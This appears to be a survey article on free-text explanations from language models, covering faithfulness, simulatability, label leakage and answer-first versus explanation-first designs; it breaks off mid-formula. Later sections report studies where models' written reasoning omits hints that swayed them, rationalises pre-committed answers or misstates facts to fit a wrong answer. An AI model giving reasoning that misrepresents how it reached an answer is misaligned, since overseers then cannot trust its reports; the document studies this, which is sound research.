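# Post-hoc rationalisation and label leakage in language-model explanations

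## What a language model's explanation of its own answer is supposed to do

A free-text explanation, also called a free-text rationale, is a sentence or short passage that gives the reasons for an answer in ordinary language. Language models routinely write one before or after they answer a question. Large collections of human explanations, from which models can learn to write their own, date from 2018. It has been hard since then to tell good explanations from bad ones, partly because people or models writing in support of a known answer tend to give that answer away, and a careless test will score the explanation higher for this.

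Sentences have an advantage over the older practice of highlighting the input words that mattered most. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a method that picks out "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors". A reader cannot tell from those words whether the model has learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman, but a sentence can make this clear. The disadvantage is that a fluent model can also write a sensible sentence that has no connection with how it reached its answer.

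Four symbols distinguish the parts of a question-answering example. One question in the CommonsenseQA dataset is "Where is a frisbee in play likely to be?", with the choices outside, park, roof, tree and air. The input *x* is the question with its choices. The gold label *y* is the answer the dataset marks as correct, here "air". The model output *ŷ* is the answer the model gives, which may be "air" or another choice, such as "park". The explanation *e* is the text that goes with the answer.

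### The questions and their human explanations

Most of the experiments draw on a handful of datasets. SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, holds 570,000 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Camburu and colleagues had crowd workers explain the correct label of each pair and named the result e-SNLI. In one pair, the first sentence describes a man leaning over a pickup truck, and the second describes him touching a truck. The label is entailment, and the worker's explanation is that leaning over the truck implies touching it.

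*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) collected 12,247 multiple-choice questions that often call for background knowledge. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) added CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), a set of explanations for these questions averaging about seven words. *Explanations for CommonsenseQA* (Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues, 2021) added ECQA, with explanations of about fifty words for 10,962 of the questions. The ECQA annotators were also asked to explain why the wrong choices are wrong. For the frisbee question, CoS-E has only "A frisbee floats on air." The ECQA entry describes a disc designed for skimming through the air, then addresses the other four answer choices.

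*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes/no questions whose intermediate steps the reader must work out. Answering the question in the title requires comparing when Aristotle lived with when the laptop was invented. Each question comes with its steps and Wikipedia paragraphs that support them, and later researchers have combined the accompanying facts to use as an explanation.

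The people who wrote the explanations in these datasets knew the correct answer, *y*, and explained it without seeing a model's output. A model trained on their explanations learns to explain *y* the way people do, which is a different skill from reporting how it arrived at its own answer, *ŷ*.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility in terms that later work mostly follows. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. They give the example of a classifier with an extra component that learns from human explanations to put the classifier's decisions into words. The component may become good at sounding like a person, but its training doesn't guarantee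 that its words match what the classifier did. They worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the explanation convincing, and assumes it gives the model's actual reasons.

Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines rule out using human ratings or gold labels to test faithfulness. A person who could tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Gold labels don't help because an explanation of a wrong answer can be just as faithful as an explanation of a right one. They also thought strict faithfulness was probably unattainable, and asked for measures that treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

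Convincing explanations of wrong answers are also a practical concern. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer was wrong. There is also no agreed test of faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the existing tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, with conclusions that can change from one task or model to another.

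### Why resemblance to a human explanation is a poor test

Early work mostly scored explanations with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts how many short runs of words a text shares with a reference text. Suppose a model answers "park" to the frisbee question and explains, "A frisbee in play is flying through the air." This sentence is close to what the annotators wrote, so it gets a good BLEU score. But it supports the answer "air", so it is very unlikely to be why the model answered "park". An explanation that supported "park" would share fewer words with the human text and score worse. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made this argument for the general case in which the gold label is A and the model predicts B.

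The e-SNLI experiments include an explanation that fits a wrong answer. The first sentence described three young men in hoods standing in a quiet street, facing the camera, and the second described three people in hoods posing for a picture. The gold label is entailment. One model answered "neutral" and explained that being in the middle of a street doesn't mean posing for a picture. Camburu and colleagues thought the model had dropped the detail about facing the camera. The explanation is a decent guide to the mistake, but it would rate poorly in a comparison with human arguments for entailment.

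Even when the answers are right, BLEU separates good explanations from bad ones poorly. When Camburu and colleagues compared one worker's explanation with two other workers' explanations of the same pair, the average score was 22.51. One model scored 22.40, but when they read its explanations for the first 100 test pairs, they judged only about 35% correct among the 80 where the label was right. Another of their models scored 27.58, well above the human figure, with about 64% correct. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) give one reason for such results in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*. A single answer can have many valid explanations, so a low score may only mean that the model chose a different one.

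### Simulatability

Another way to test an explanation is to see what somebody can do with it. A simulator is a person or a second model that tries to predict *ŷ*, and a model is simulatable to the extent that the simulator succeeds. Write Acc(*ŷ* | *x*, *e*) for the share of cases in which the simulator predicts the model's output correctly from the input and the explanation together, and Acc(*ŷ* | *x*) for the share it gets from the input alone. The basic measure is the difference between them:

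gain = Acc(*ŷ* | *x*, *e*) − Acc(*ŷ* | *x*)

If a simulator predicts 70 of 100 answers from the questions alone, and 82 when it also has the explanations, the gain is 12 percentage points. The subtraction is necessary because a simulator that is good at the task can often guess *ŷ* without an explanation. The target is *ŷ* even when *ŷ* is wrong. A simulator that reads the sentence about flying through the air will probably predict "air". If the model's answer was "park", the explanation does not raise the gain, and it lowers the gain if the simulator would have predicted "park" without it.

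Human simulators are slow. Hase and colleagues simulated 600 examples themselves, which took 1,800 separate responses, and otherwise relied on T5, a text-to-text language model that they trained for the purpose. Model simulators have a different weakness. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that they can match many of a classifier's errors without seeing any examples of its behaviour. Normally in this set-up, the simulator first studies such examples, with or without explanations, and then predicts the classifier's outputs on new inputs. The classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would score 0.5. Given only the task description and the class names, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets, which required them to agree with at least 40% of the classifier's errors.

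The explanations then changed the simulators' predictions only a little. Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mostly solve the task themselves, in ways that happen to resemble the classifier's, but they do not take this as proof that the explanations went unused. A small gain is therefore hard to interpret, because the explanation may contain little useful information or the simulator may have made little use of it.

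The newest results are mixed on whether a model's explanation of one answer helps predict its other answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave predictors a model's explanation of one answer and asked them how the model would answer a slightly different question. Across 18 models, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no gain from the explanations of two Qwen models before any special training, and suggests that the results may differ because the tasks do.

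### What the explanation is for

Suppose again that the model answers "park". The explanation could reveal the model's reasons, which might be just a habit of associating frisbees with parks. It could instead justify the correct answer, "air", regardless of what the model chose. Or it could inform the reader by providing a useful fact about frisbees or about the model.

Measures of explanation quality often mix these aims. ECQA is explicitly about justification, as Aggarwal and colleagues set out to explain the gold answer without regard to any model. Wiegreffe and colleagues started from simulatability but replaced the model's answer *ŷ* with the gold answer *y*, so their score is Acc(*y* | *x*, *e*) − Acc(*y* | *x*). They did this because their experiments added noise, and the model's outputs often became too degenerate to simulate. As a result, the score measures how much an explanation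 helps someone predict the right answer rather than the model's answer. The two differ only when the model is wrong, which is when one would most like to know what it was doing.

Usefulness is a separate property. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), also by Jacovi and Goldberg, lists several other uses for explanations, including teaching, assigning blame and persuading.

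Researchers disagree about whether simulatability measures faithfulness or usefulness. Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Poché and colleagues treat simulatability as a measure of usefulness and contrast it with faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) presents it as a special case of faithfulness, then uses it to capture usefulness. The link with faithfulness seems stronger when the simulator has to predict the model's answer on a new input, because knowing the original answer is then not enough. On the same input, a gain in the simulator's accuracy shows only that *e* carries information about *ŷ*, which it can do most simply by stating *ŷ*.

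### Two uses of "rationalising"

In this literature, "rationale" means an explanation, but "rationalising" has a narrower sense. Rajani and colleagues, and later Hase and colleagues, call a model "rationalising" if it generates its explanation with the answer among its inputs, and "reasoning" if it generates the explanation from *x* alone.

Wiegreffe and colleagues use "self-rationalising" to mean only that a single model outputs both the answer and the explanation, where a pipeline would use two models. Hase and colleagues trained one such model without letting the explanation depend on the answer, so in their terms it works in the reasoning mode even though it is self-rationalising. Herrewijnen and colleagues use "rationalization capability" more loosely, for a model's general ability to write justifications.

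### One question, four explanations

A simple way to test a measure is to apply it to explanations whose merits are already clear. Suppose the model correctly answers "air" to the frisbee question, and there are four candidate explanations for that answer.

| Name | Explanation of the answer "air" |
|---|---|
| Reason | A frisbee counts as in play from the throw until the catch. |
| Restatement | A frisbee in play is likely to be in the air. |
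| Reason plus restatement | A frisbee counts as in play from the throw until the catch. A frisbee in play is likely to be in the air. |
| Irrelevant sentence | Frisbees come in many colours. |

The reason never names the answer. The reader has to infer that a frisbee between the throw and the catch is flying, and this inference gives some ground for preferring "air" to "park" or "outside", which are true of many frisbees that nobody is playing with. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) call this kind of restatement a vacuous rationale, one that combines the question and the answer into one statement and adds nothing. Their example is the explanation that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator, given for the answer "refrigerator".

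In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) built a similar set for StrategyQA and described how a good measure should score it. The reason should score about the same with or without the restatement attached, and both versions should score well above the restatement alone. The irrelevant sentence should get no credit.

The plain accuracy gain fails this test badly. With *y* as the target, Jiang and colleagues measured a gain of 0.138 for the human-written facts, 0.376 for vacuous sentences, and 0.406 for a sentence that only gives the answer. When they put the facts before that last sentence, the gain was still 0.406.

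## How answer-first and explanation-first models are built

A model that answers a question and explains the answer assigns a probability to every possible pair of answer and explanation, p(*ŷ*, *e* | *x*). There are two ways to split this probability into steps, and Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, use them to define the two main designs:

predict-then-explain: p(*ŷ*, *e* | *x*) = p(*ŷ* | *x*) × p(*e* | *x*, *ŷ*)

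explain-then-predict: p(*ŷ*, *e* | *x*) = p(*e* | *x*) × p(*ŷ* | *x*, *e*)

The two right-hand sides are equal, so the order would not matter for a model that had learned all these probabilities perfectly and sampled from them. Real models learn them imperfectly and usually choose the most likely first part before generating the second, so a mistake in the first part can affect the second. Many explain-then-predict systems also hide the question from the second step, which replaces p(*ŷ* | *x*, *e*) with p(*ŷ* | *e*). This changes the model, because the question can then affect the answer only through the explanation.

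### Answer first

Camburu and colleagues' 2018 predict-then-explain model uses an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes text word by word, to turn an SNLI sentence pair into a list of numbers. A classifier uses those numbers to choose entailment, contradiction or neutral. Another LSTM uses the same numbers to write the explanation, with the label inserted as its first word.

During training, the inserted word is the gold label, because annotators wrote their explanations to support that label. At test time, the model inserts its own prediction. It therefore learns p(*e* | *x*, *y*) but has to generate explanations from p(*e* | *x*, *ŷ*). When it wrongly predicts "neutral", it has to justify a label that no annotator justified for that pair, and it will tend to write the kind of explanation annotators wrote for other neutral pairs.

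Rajani and colleagues got the same ordering from a pretrained language model, the original GPT, by changing its prompt. The prompt gave the question, the choices and the answer, followed by the word "because", and they trained GPT to continue with the human explanation. Special training is no longer needed. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) first asks a model for only an answer, then asks in a follow-up message why it gave that answer.

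### Explanation first

Camburu and colleagues also trained one network to generate an explanation from the sentence pair alone, and a separate network to predict the label from the explanation alone. They trained the second network on human explanations, and it predicted the gold label from such explanations 96.83% of the time.

The e-SNLI paper warned that a label cannot always be inferred from its explanation alone. For example, "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". Predicting the label from the explanation was workable because most e-SNLI explanations happen to reveal it.

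Rajani and colleagues' explanation-first prompt left out the answer and ended with "commonsense says", which GPT completed. BERT, a pretrained model that they trained as a classifier, then scored each answer choice separately, given the question and the explanation. This second step models p(*ŷ* | *x*, *e*). Because BERT also saw the question, it could use the explanation or ignore it.

### One model for both

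Wiegreffe and colleagues studied a self-rationalising T5 that writes the answer, then the word "explanation", then the explanation, all in one line of text. Each word T5 writes depends on the words before it, so the model is predict-then-explain with one set of weights.

Hase and colleagues also trained a single T5, but ran it twice on each question, using a prefix to tell it whether to answer or explain. The input to the explaining run includes the predicted answer only in the rationalising version. The reasoning version is p(*ŷ* | *x*) × p(*e* | *x*), so only the question and the shared weights link its answer to its explanation. The name "reasoning" is a little misleading, since the answer does not come from the explanation in this model either.

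A joint model could learn to answer well and to imitate human explanations well as two largely unrelated skills. To test for this, Wiegreffe and colleagues added increasing noise to the model's internal representation of the question. Answers and explanations stayed sound up to about the same level of noise, then broke down together. They also found that removing the words that mattered most for the answer damaged the explanations more than removing random words did, and vice versa. They describe these properties as necessary conditions for faithfulness. I would not read more into them, since two separate skills that both rely on understanding the question would also fail together once the question became unreadable.

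### An explanation for every candidate

Hase and colleagues introduced ST-RA, a design in which one T5 writes an explanation supporting each answer choice. For the frisbee question, this gives five explanations, one each for outside, park, roof, tree and air. A second T5 then reads the question with the explanation for "air" and gives the probability of "air", and does the same for the other four choices.

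These probabilities come from five different inputs, so they need not add up to one. Hase and colleagues divide each by the total. If *aᵢ* is a candidate and *sᵢ* is the question together with the explanation for that candidate, then

P(*aᵢ*) = p(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*) / Σⱼ p(*aⱼ* | *sⱼ*)

Suppose the raw figures are 0.30 for "air", 0.15 for "park", 0.10 for "outside", 0.03 for "roof" and 0.02 for "tree". Dividing each by their sum, 0.60, gives "air" a share of 0.50 and "park" a share of 0.25. Training raises the correct choice's share.

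Hase and colleagues class the design as rationalising because the explanation generator is always given a candidate answer. But the system chooses its answer only after all five explanations have been generated, and the choice depends on all of them, since a more convincing explanation for "park" would reduce the share of "air". The user would normally see only the explanation for the winning answer, "air", which doesn't show why the case for "park" was weaker.

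Kumar and Talukdar (2020) built a similar system, NILE, for e-SNLI. They trained three generators, each on the human explanations for one label, and a scoring model that takes all three generated explanations as input, usually along with the sentence pair. One version of the scorer can use a bad explanation as evidence against its label. For example, if the explanation offered for entailment is "A dog is a cat", the right label is probably contradiction.

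However, the scorer could take a shortcut that ignores the explanation's content. People word explanations differently for different labels, so it could recognise an entailment explanation from its phrasing, then judge from the pair alone whether entailment is correct. Kumar and Talukdar tested this by replacing each explanation with a random one written for the same label but a different pair. Accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so the content had mattered little. They then retrained the scorer with mismatched explanations as negative examples, and the same replacement cut accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%, close to chance for three labels. The retrained scorer clearly depends on the explanation fitting the pair, but it was trained on almost exactly this test, and Kumar and Talukdar accept that it may have learned other shortcuts.

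Researchers disagree about what to call these systems. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* lists NILE as explain-then-predict, although NILE's generators work from labels much as ST-RA's does. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) list NILE as interpretable by design and classify Rajani and colleagues' system as post-hoc, even though its main version explains first. Classifying each system by what its parts receive as input is safer.

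| Design | Input to the explanation | Input to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Question and chosen answer | Question |
| Explanation first, question hidden | Question | Explanation |
| Explanation first, question kept | Question | Question and explanation |
| One model run twice, reasoning version | Question | Question |
| One explanation per candidate | Question and one candidate | Question and all the explanations |

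### Early comparisons of the two orders

The models in these comparisons are long out of date, and the results matter mainly because people still make arguments that began with them. Camburu and colleagues found that a model that answered before explaining was almost as accurate (83.96%) as the same network with no explanations (84.01%). Accuracy fell to 81.59% when the model explained first, or 81.71% with attention, a mechanism that lets the network look back at individual words of the input.

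The explanations, however, seemed better when the model explained first. The answer-first model mentioned earlier got 34.68% of its explanations correct, compared with 49.8% for the explanation-first model without attention and 64.27% for the one with attention. Camburu and colleagues concluded that when a model explains first, there is more reason to trust that it reached a correct label for the right reasons.

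I don't think we can conclude much about order from these figures. The answer-first model had no attention, so the closest comparison is with the 49.8% figure. Camburu and colleagues also selected the answer-first model for its label accuracy, but the explanation-first models for how well they predicted the words of human explanations.

The percentages may also cover different items. The 34.68% excludes the 20 pairs that the model labelled wrongly. Camburu and colleagues present the other two percentages as results for the first 100 explanations. If that means all 100, the comparable answer-first figure would be about 28%. However, Kumar and Talukdar list the 64.27% as a share of correctly labelled pairs.

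The difference in explanation quality went away with stronger models. Kumar and Talukdar rebuilt the explanation-first design with pretrained models and compared it with an answer-first system that picked a label and then took the matching explanation from one of NILE's three generators. When the label was right, annotators accepted about 92% of the explanation-first system's explanations and about 90% of the answer-first system's. The answer-first system was more accurate, at 91.49% against 86.22%. On sentence pairs from a different dataset, MNLI, its accuracy was 79% against 56%, and annotators accepted 69% of its explanations when the label was right, against 47% for the explanation-first system.

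Explaining first initially did better on commonsense questions. Rajani and colleagues used generated explanations to raise BERT's accuracy from 63.8% to 72.6% on the development questions of the first version of CommonsenseQA, which had three choices per question. On the test questions of the harder, five-choice version, the explanations lowered accuracy slightly, from 56.7% to 55.7%. BERT sometimes chose a wrong answer on these questions even when the explanation contained the correct one.

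Rajani and colleagues also showed people explanations without the questions and asked them to pick the answer. People picked correctly 42% of the time, whether GPT's explanations were written before or after the answer. Including the answer in the prompt apparently did not make the explanations more revealing. The two sets of explanations were often identical or differed only in word order, so the answer may have had little effect on what GPT wrote. The test was also not very sensitive, since people picked correctly only 52% of the time with human explanations, and guessing among three choices would give about 33%.

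Hase and colleagues later trained all four of their designs on T5 and found no significant differences in accuracy, but the rationalising designs scored higher on the study's measure of explanation quality, which adjusts for label leakage.

### The case against explaining first

Kumar and Talukdar pointed out that a model cannot explain the correct answer without first inferring it. If the training explanations all support the gold label, an explainer that sees only the question has to predict the label internally and then generate an explanation to support that prediction. The explanation may therefore be a rationalisation even though it appears before the answer.

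Wiegreffe and colleagues followed up on this argument by testing how well such an explainer guesses. They trained a T5 to predict the gold answer from human explanations alone (for CommonsenseQA, it also saw the answer choices, but not the question), and then gave it generated explanations. The last column of the table shows results for a separate T5 that also saw the question.

| Dataset | Human explanation | Explanation-first model | Joint model | Human explanation and question |
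|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.67% | 89.11% | 90.52% | 98.72% |
| CoS-E, three choices | 84.84% | 53.47% | 62.00% | 90.42% |
| CoS-E, five choices | 68.63% | 45.45% | 53.15% | 80.84% |

The joint model's explanations point to the correct answer more often, especially on CoS-E, where there is less training data. Wiegreffe and colleagues take this to show that training on the answers helps a model write good explanations. The joint model may also score higher because it writes its answer before its explanation, so it can repeat the answer in the explanation, which raises its score on this test.

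Both models did poorly on the other measure, the accuracy gained by adding an explanation to the question. Human explanations added between 8 and 21 percentage points. The explanation-first model's explanations lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on e-SNLI and by more than 12 on both versions of CoS-E, while the joint model's lowered it by about 1 point on e-SNLI and about 6 on CoS-E. The joint model's explanations did less harm, but a T5 trained to use human explanations would still have done better without either model's explanations.

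Pipelines that hide the question also rely on what Wiegreffe and colleagues call the sufficiency assumption, that the explanation alone contains enough to determine the answer. This is reasonable when the explanation is a passage copied from a document and includes the answer, but less so when it is free text, which people usually write to go with a question. One CoS-E question asks what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do, and the explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. A model that sees only this sentence and the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" has to work out what the question was.

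The last column of the table measures what the explanations leave out. Restoring the question adds about 12 points on the five-choice version of CoS-E but only 1 point on e-SNLI, where Camburu and colleagues had asked for explanations that made sense on their own. Wiegreffe and colleagues object that asking for self-contained explanations makes the task unnatural. Humans wrote the explanations in both datasets, so these results do not depend on how well a model writes.

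Jang and Lukasiewicz found that much of the pipeline's poor accuracy came from a mismatch between training and testing. The answering model usually learns from human explanations but is tested with generated ones, which are worse. When they trained it on generated explanations instead, with the question included, accuracy on the five-choice CoS-E questions rose from 46.93% to 55.94%. An answer-first system built on the same T5 reached 57.74%. On the three-choice questions, both approaches scored about 65%.

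Answering first still has an advantage when explanations are scarce. The answering model is trained only on questions and labels, so its accuracy stayed at 90.81% with a tenth of the e-SNLI explanations, while the standard explanation-first pipeline fell to 83.87%.

Jang and Lukasiewicz also repeated the experiment of recovering the gold answer from the explanation alone. On five-choice CoS-E, they recovered it from 57.99% of the answer-first explanations and 36.15% of the explanation-first ones. The first figure is nearly the same as the answer-first system's own accuracy, 57.74%, as one would expect if its explanations revealed whichever answer it had chosen. The higher recovery rate is therefore not evidence of better reasons.

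### What a pipeline guarantees

Of these designs, only a pipeline that hides the question from the second model guarantees that the answer is produced from the explanation. The second model receives nothing except *e*, so anything the first model worked out about the question must appear in *e* in some form to affect the answer. A joint model doesn't provide this guarantee, and someone who needs to audit a system might reasonably give up some accuracy to get it.

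The guarantee no longer holds if the second model also receives the question. In one version of NILE, the scorer received the sentence pair followed by all three explanations in one sequence, and reached 91.7%. When Kumar and Talukdar erased the explanations at test time, it still reached 91.2%. The explanations therefore contributed little to this scorer's result, even though they came before the answer. Jang and Lukasiewicz's answering model could likewise have learned to rely on the question and disregard poor explanations, which might explain the recovery they saw.

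Hiding the question from the model that picks the label again guarantees that the label depends on the explanations, but it lowers accuracy. The versions of NILE that score the explanations alone reached between 84% and 88% accuracy on the SNLI test set, compared with about 91% for the versions that also see the premise and hypothesis.

Even then, the answer is guaranteed to depend on the explanation's text but not on its reasoning. An explainer that has guessed "neutral" can write in the typical style of a neutral explanation, and the second model can infer the label from that style without using the argument. Madsen and colleagues repeat Jacovi and Goldberg's warning, which seems right here, that someone still has to verify the claim that a method is inherently interpretable.

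### The two orders as prompts

With larger language models, researchers could set the order in the prompt. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, gave four models a handful of solved examples and then a new question. The examples had no explanations, explanations after the answers, or explanations before them. The models always output the most likely next word, so an explanation written after an answer could not affect that answer, although the explanations in the solved examples could.

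The experiments used three tasks with 250 test questions each. The synthetic task lists made-up facts about people and asks questions such as who hangs out with a student, which take two of the facts to answer. Adversarial HotpotQA asks questions about several paragraphs, some of which are included to mislead. The third task is e-SNLI. Each table cell gives accuracy in per cent with no explanation, with the answer first, and with the explanation first.

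| Model | Synthetic | Adversarial HotpotQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (175B) | 40.5 / 40.2 / 29.6 | 49.7 / 43.3 / 52.6 | 44.0 / 43.4 / 39.3 |
| GPT-3 | 49.5 / 51.3 / 47.1 | 49.1 / 48.7 / 54.1 | 43.3 / 48.7 / 40.4 |
| InstructGPT | 54.8 / 53.6 / 58.5 | 53.2 / 51.5 / 58.2 | 56.8 / 59.4 / 41.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72.0 / 81.1 / 86.9 | 77.7 / 77.2 / 82.4 | 69.1 / 69.4 / 75.6 |

Across four models and three tasks, explaining first beat answering first in seven of the twelve comparisons. All four models did better with the explanation first on HotpotQA, but three did worse on e-SNLI, InstructGPT by almost 18 points. Only text-davinci-002, the strongest of the four, did better with the explanation first on all three tasks. Many of the smaller differences are within the variation between sets of solved examples.

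Ye and Durrett also checked whether the explanations were factual, meaning that they agreed with the text in the question, and consistent, meaning that they supported the model's answer. On the synthetic task, InstructGPT's explanations were consistent 64.8% of the time when they came before the answer and 95.2% when they came after it, but the share that were factual fell from 72.8% to 51.6%. The other three models' explanations were also more consistent and less factual on this task when the answer came first.

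This trade-off arises because the facts in a synthetic question support only one answer. A model that has already given a wrong answer can either state facts that do not support it or misstate the facts, and these models mostly misstated them. With answer-first prompts, InstructGPT's explanations were factual about as often as its answers were right (51.6% and 54.8%). The pattern was less clear on HotpotQA, where answering first made InstructGPT's explanations both less factual and less consistent.

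### Current models

Writing the explanation first, known as chain-of-thought prompting, is now common practice, and recent studies mostly test the effect of reversing the order. In the broadest comparison, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) ran both orders on 75 models, including open models of up to 72 billion parameters. They inserted single words into questions and measured how much the answer probabilities changed. When models explained first, their answers were more confident and the inserted words caused fewer intermediate shifts in probability. This makes sense because the answer then follows an explanation that usually supports one option.

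Answering first can hurt performance when a problem needs working out. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a prompt that guided the model through a structured analysis stopped helping once the instructions also required the model to state its conclusion first. The experiments used variations on a single puzzle, so they don't show how common the effect is.

Answering first can also help. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system in which a model looks at an image and chooses the correct statement from several. Asking for the answer before the justification lowered the error score from 0.092 to 0.050 for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 0.142 to 0.082 for one with 3 billion. The smaller model answering first did better than the larger one explaining first. Of the larger model's 500 answers, the change corrected 29 and made 8 correct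 ones wrong. The paper's explanation is that reasoning aloud about a wrong statement can lead a model to choose it. A few explanation-first replies from another model hit the length limit before reaching an answer, but leaving those out barely changed its score.

*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) compared the two orders in two other image-reading models, Qwen-VL and LLaVA, and found that changing the order could change the answer. Training on explanations made the models more consistent across orders, but the order still had some effect, mostly on tasks that combine several steps. Together with the 2022 results, this suggests that neither order is better in general, and that the choice depends on whether the task benefits from working things out or from a quick look.

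The order of the text has also become a weaker guide to the order of the computation. Many current models write out long reasoning before their visible reply, so a reply that opens with the answer may still be based on earlier reasoning. Diffusion language models do not have to write from left to right, so they could in principle fill in the reasoning first and then the answer above it. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) tests these models with one prompt that requires the reasoning before the answer and another that requires the answer first.

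## Whether writing the explanation first makes it a cause of the answer

Before a language model writes a word, it turns the prompt into activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute in sequence. For the frisbee question, these activations may already favour "air". Everything the model writes afterwards depends on them, so it can produce several sentences about throwing and catching that lead to "air" because the activations already favoured that answer. A reader can't tell from the text whether the final answer depends on those sentences or comes directly from the question, which is still part of the model's input.

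If the model has settled on "air" internally before the reasoning begins, "air" is a pre-committed answer and the reasoning is a post-hoc rationalisation. Kumar and Talukdar's argument raised this possibility. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that reasoning written before an answer does not necessarily cause it. To test whether it does, researchers either alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or look inside the model for an answer that is already there before the reasoning begins.

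### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

The suspicion that step-by-step reasoning might be rationalisation owes much to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added hints to prompts suggesting a particular answer. The hints shifted the models' answers, but the reasoning never mentioned them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) treats this as the founding demonstration of the problem in modern language models.

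Those hints were artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same problem in ordinary questions. They used 4,834 pairs of yes/no questions that cannot have the same answer. In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" 198 times out of 200 when asked whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, and "no" 126 times out of 200 when asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. For the first question, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. For the second, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

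Arcuschin and colleagues counted a model as unfaithful on a pair of questions only if its accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, it was biased towards "yes" or "no" on that whole type of question, and its errors were in the direction of that bias. By this count, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%. All three models are now old.

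Arcuschin and colleagues think the models rationalise a leaning towards one answer, but they do not consider the direction of causation settled. The wording of a question might instead affect which facts the model recalls, and those facts might then produce the answer. In that case the reasoning would be a real but unreliable cause of the answer. However, they found that activations from before the reasoning partly encode the leaning, which favours rationalisation.

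### Removing or corrupting the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to an assistant model with 175 billion parameters, cut its reasoning off after each sentence, and asked for an answer at once. If the model's answer already matched the one it gave after its full reasoning, the remaining sentences had not changed it. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

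In a second test, another model put a mistake into one sentence of the explanation, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. After the 24% was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. The eight tasks ranked in almost the same order on both tests.

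How much the reasoning affected answers had little to do with how much it improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from Chinese civil service exams, the reasoning affected the model's answers more than on any other task except AQuA, but raised accuracy by only 1 point. Reasoning can therefore be a cause of the answer without making it much more likely to be correct.

An unchanged answer is also weaker evidence of rationalisation than it might seem, because a model that can get to "air" with or without reasoning may still have got there through the reasoning when it wrote some. For more detail, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, measured the probability of the final answer after every step. They used mostly commonsense and analytical questions, where reasoning tends to add little accuracy.

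The final answer differed from the initial one in 25% of cases for ordinary instruction-tuned models, 24% for models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and 65% for distilled models, which are trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The distilled models' confidence in the final answer often jumped near the end, while that of the instruction-tuned models mostly stayed flat. One reasoning model, QwQ-32B, showed clear shifts in confidence even when its final answer matched its initial one, so it may have considered and rejected alternatives.

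Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turned such interventions into three scores. Let *p* be the probability the model gives its answer after its own reasoning, and *q* the probability of the same answer with no reasoning. Then

necessity = (log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*)

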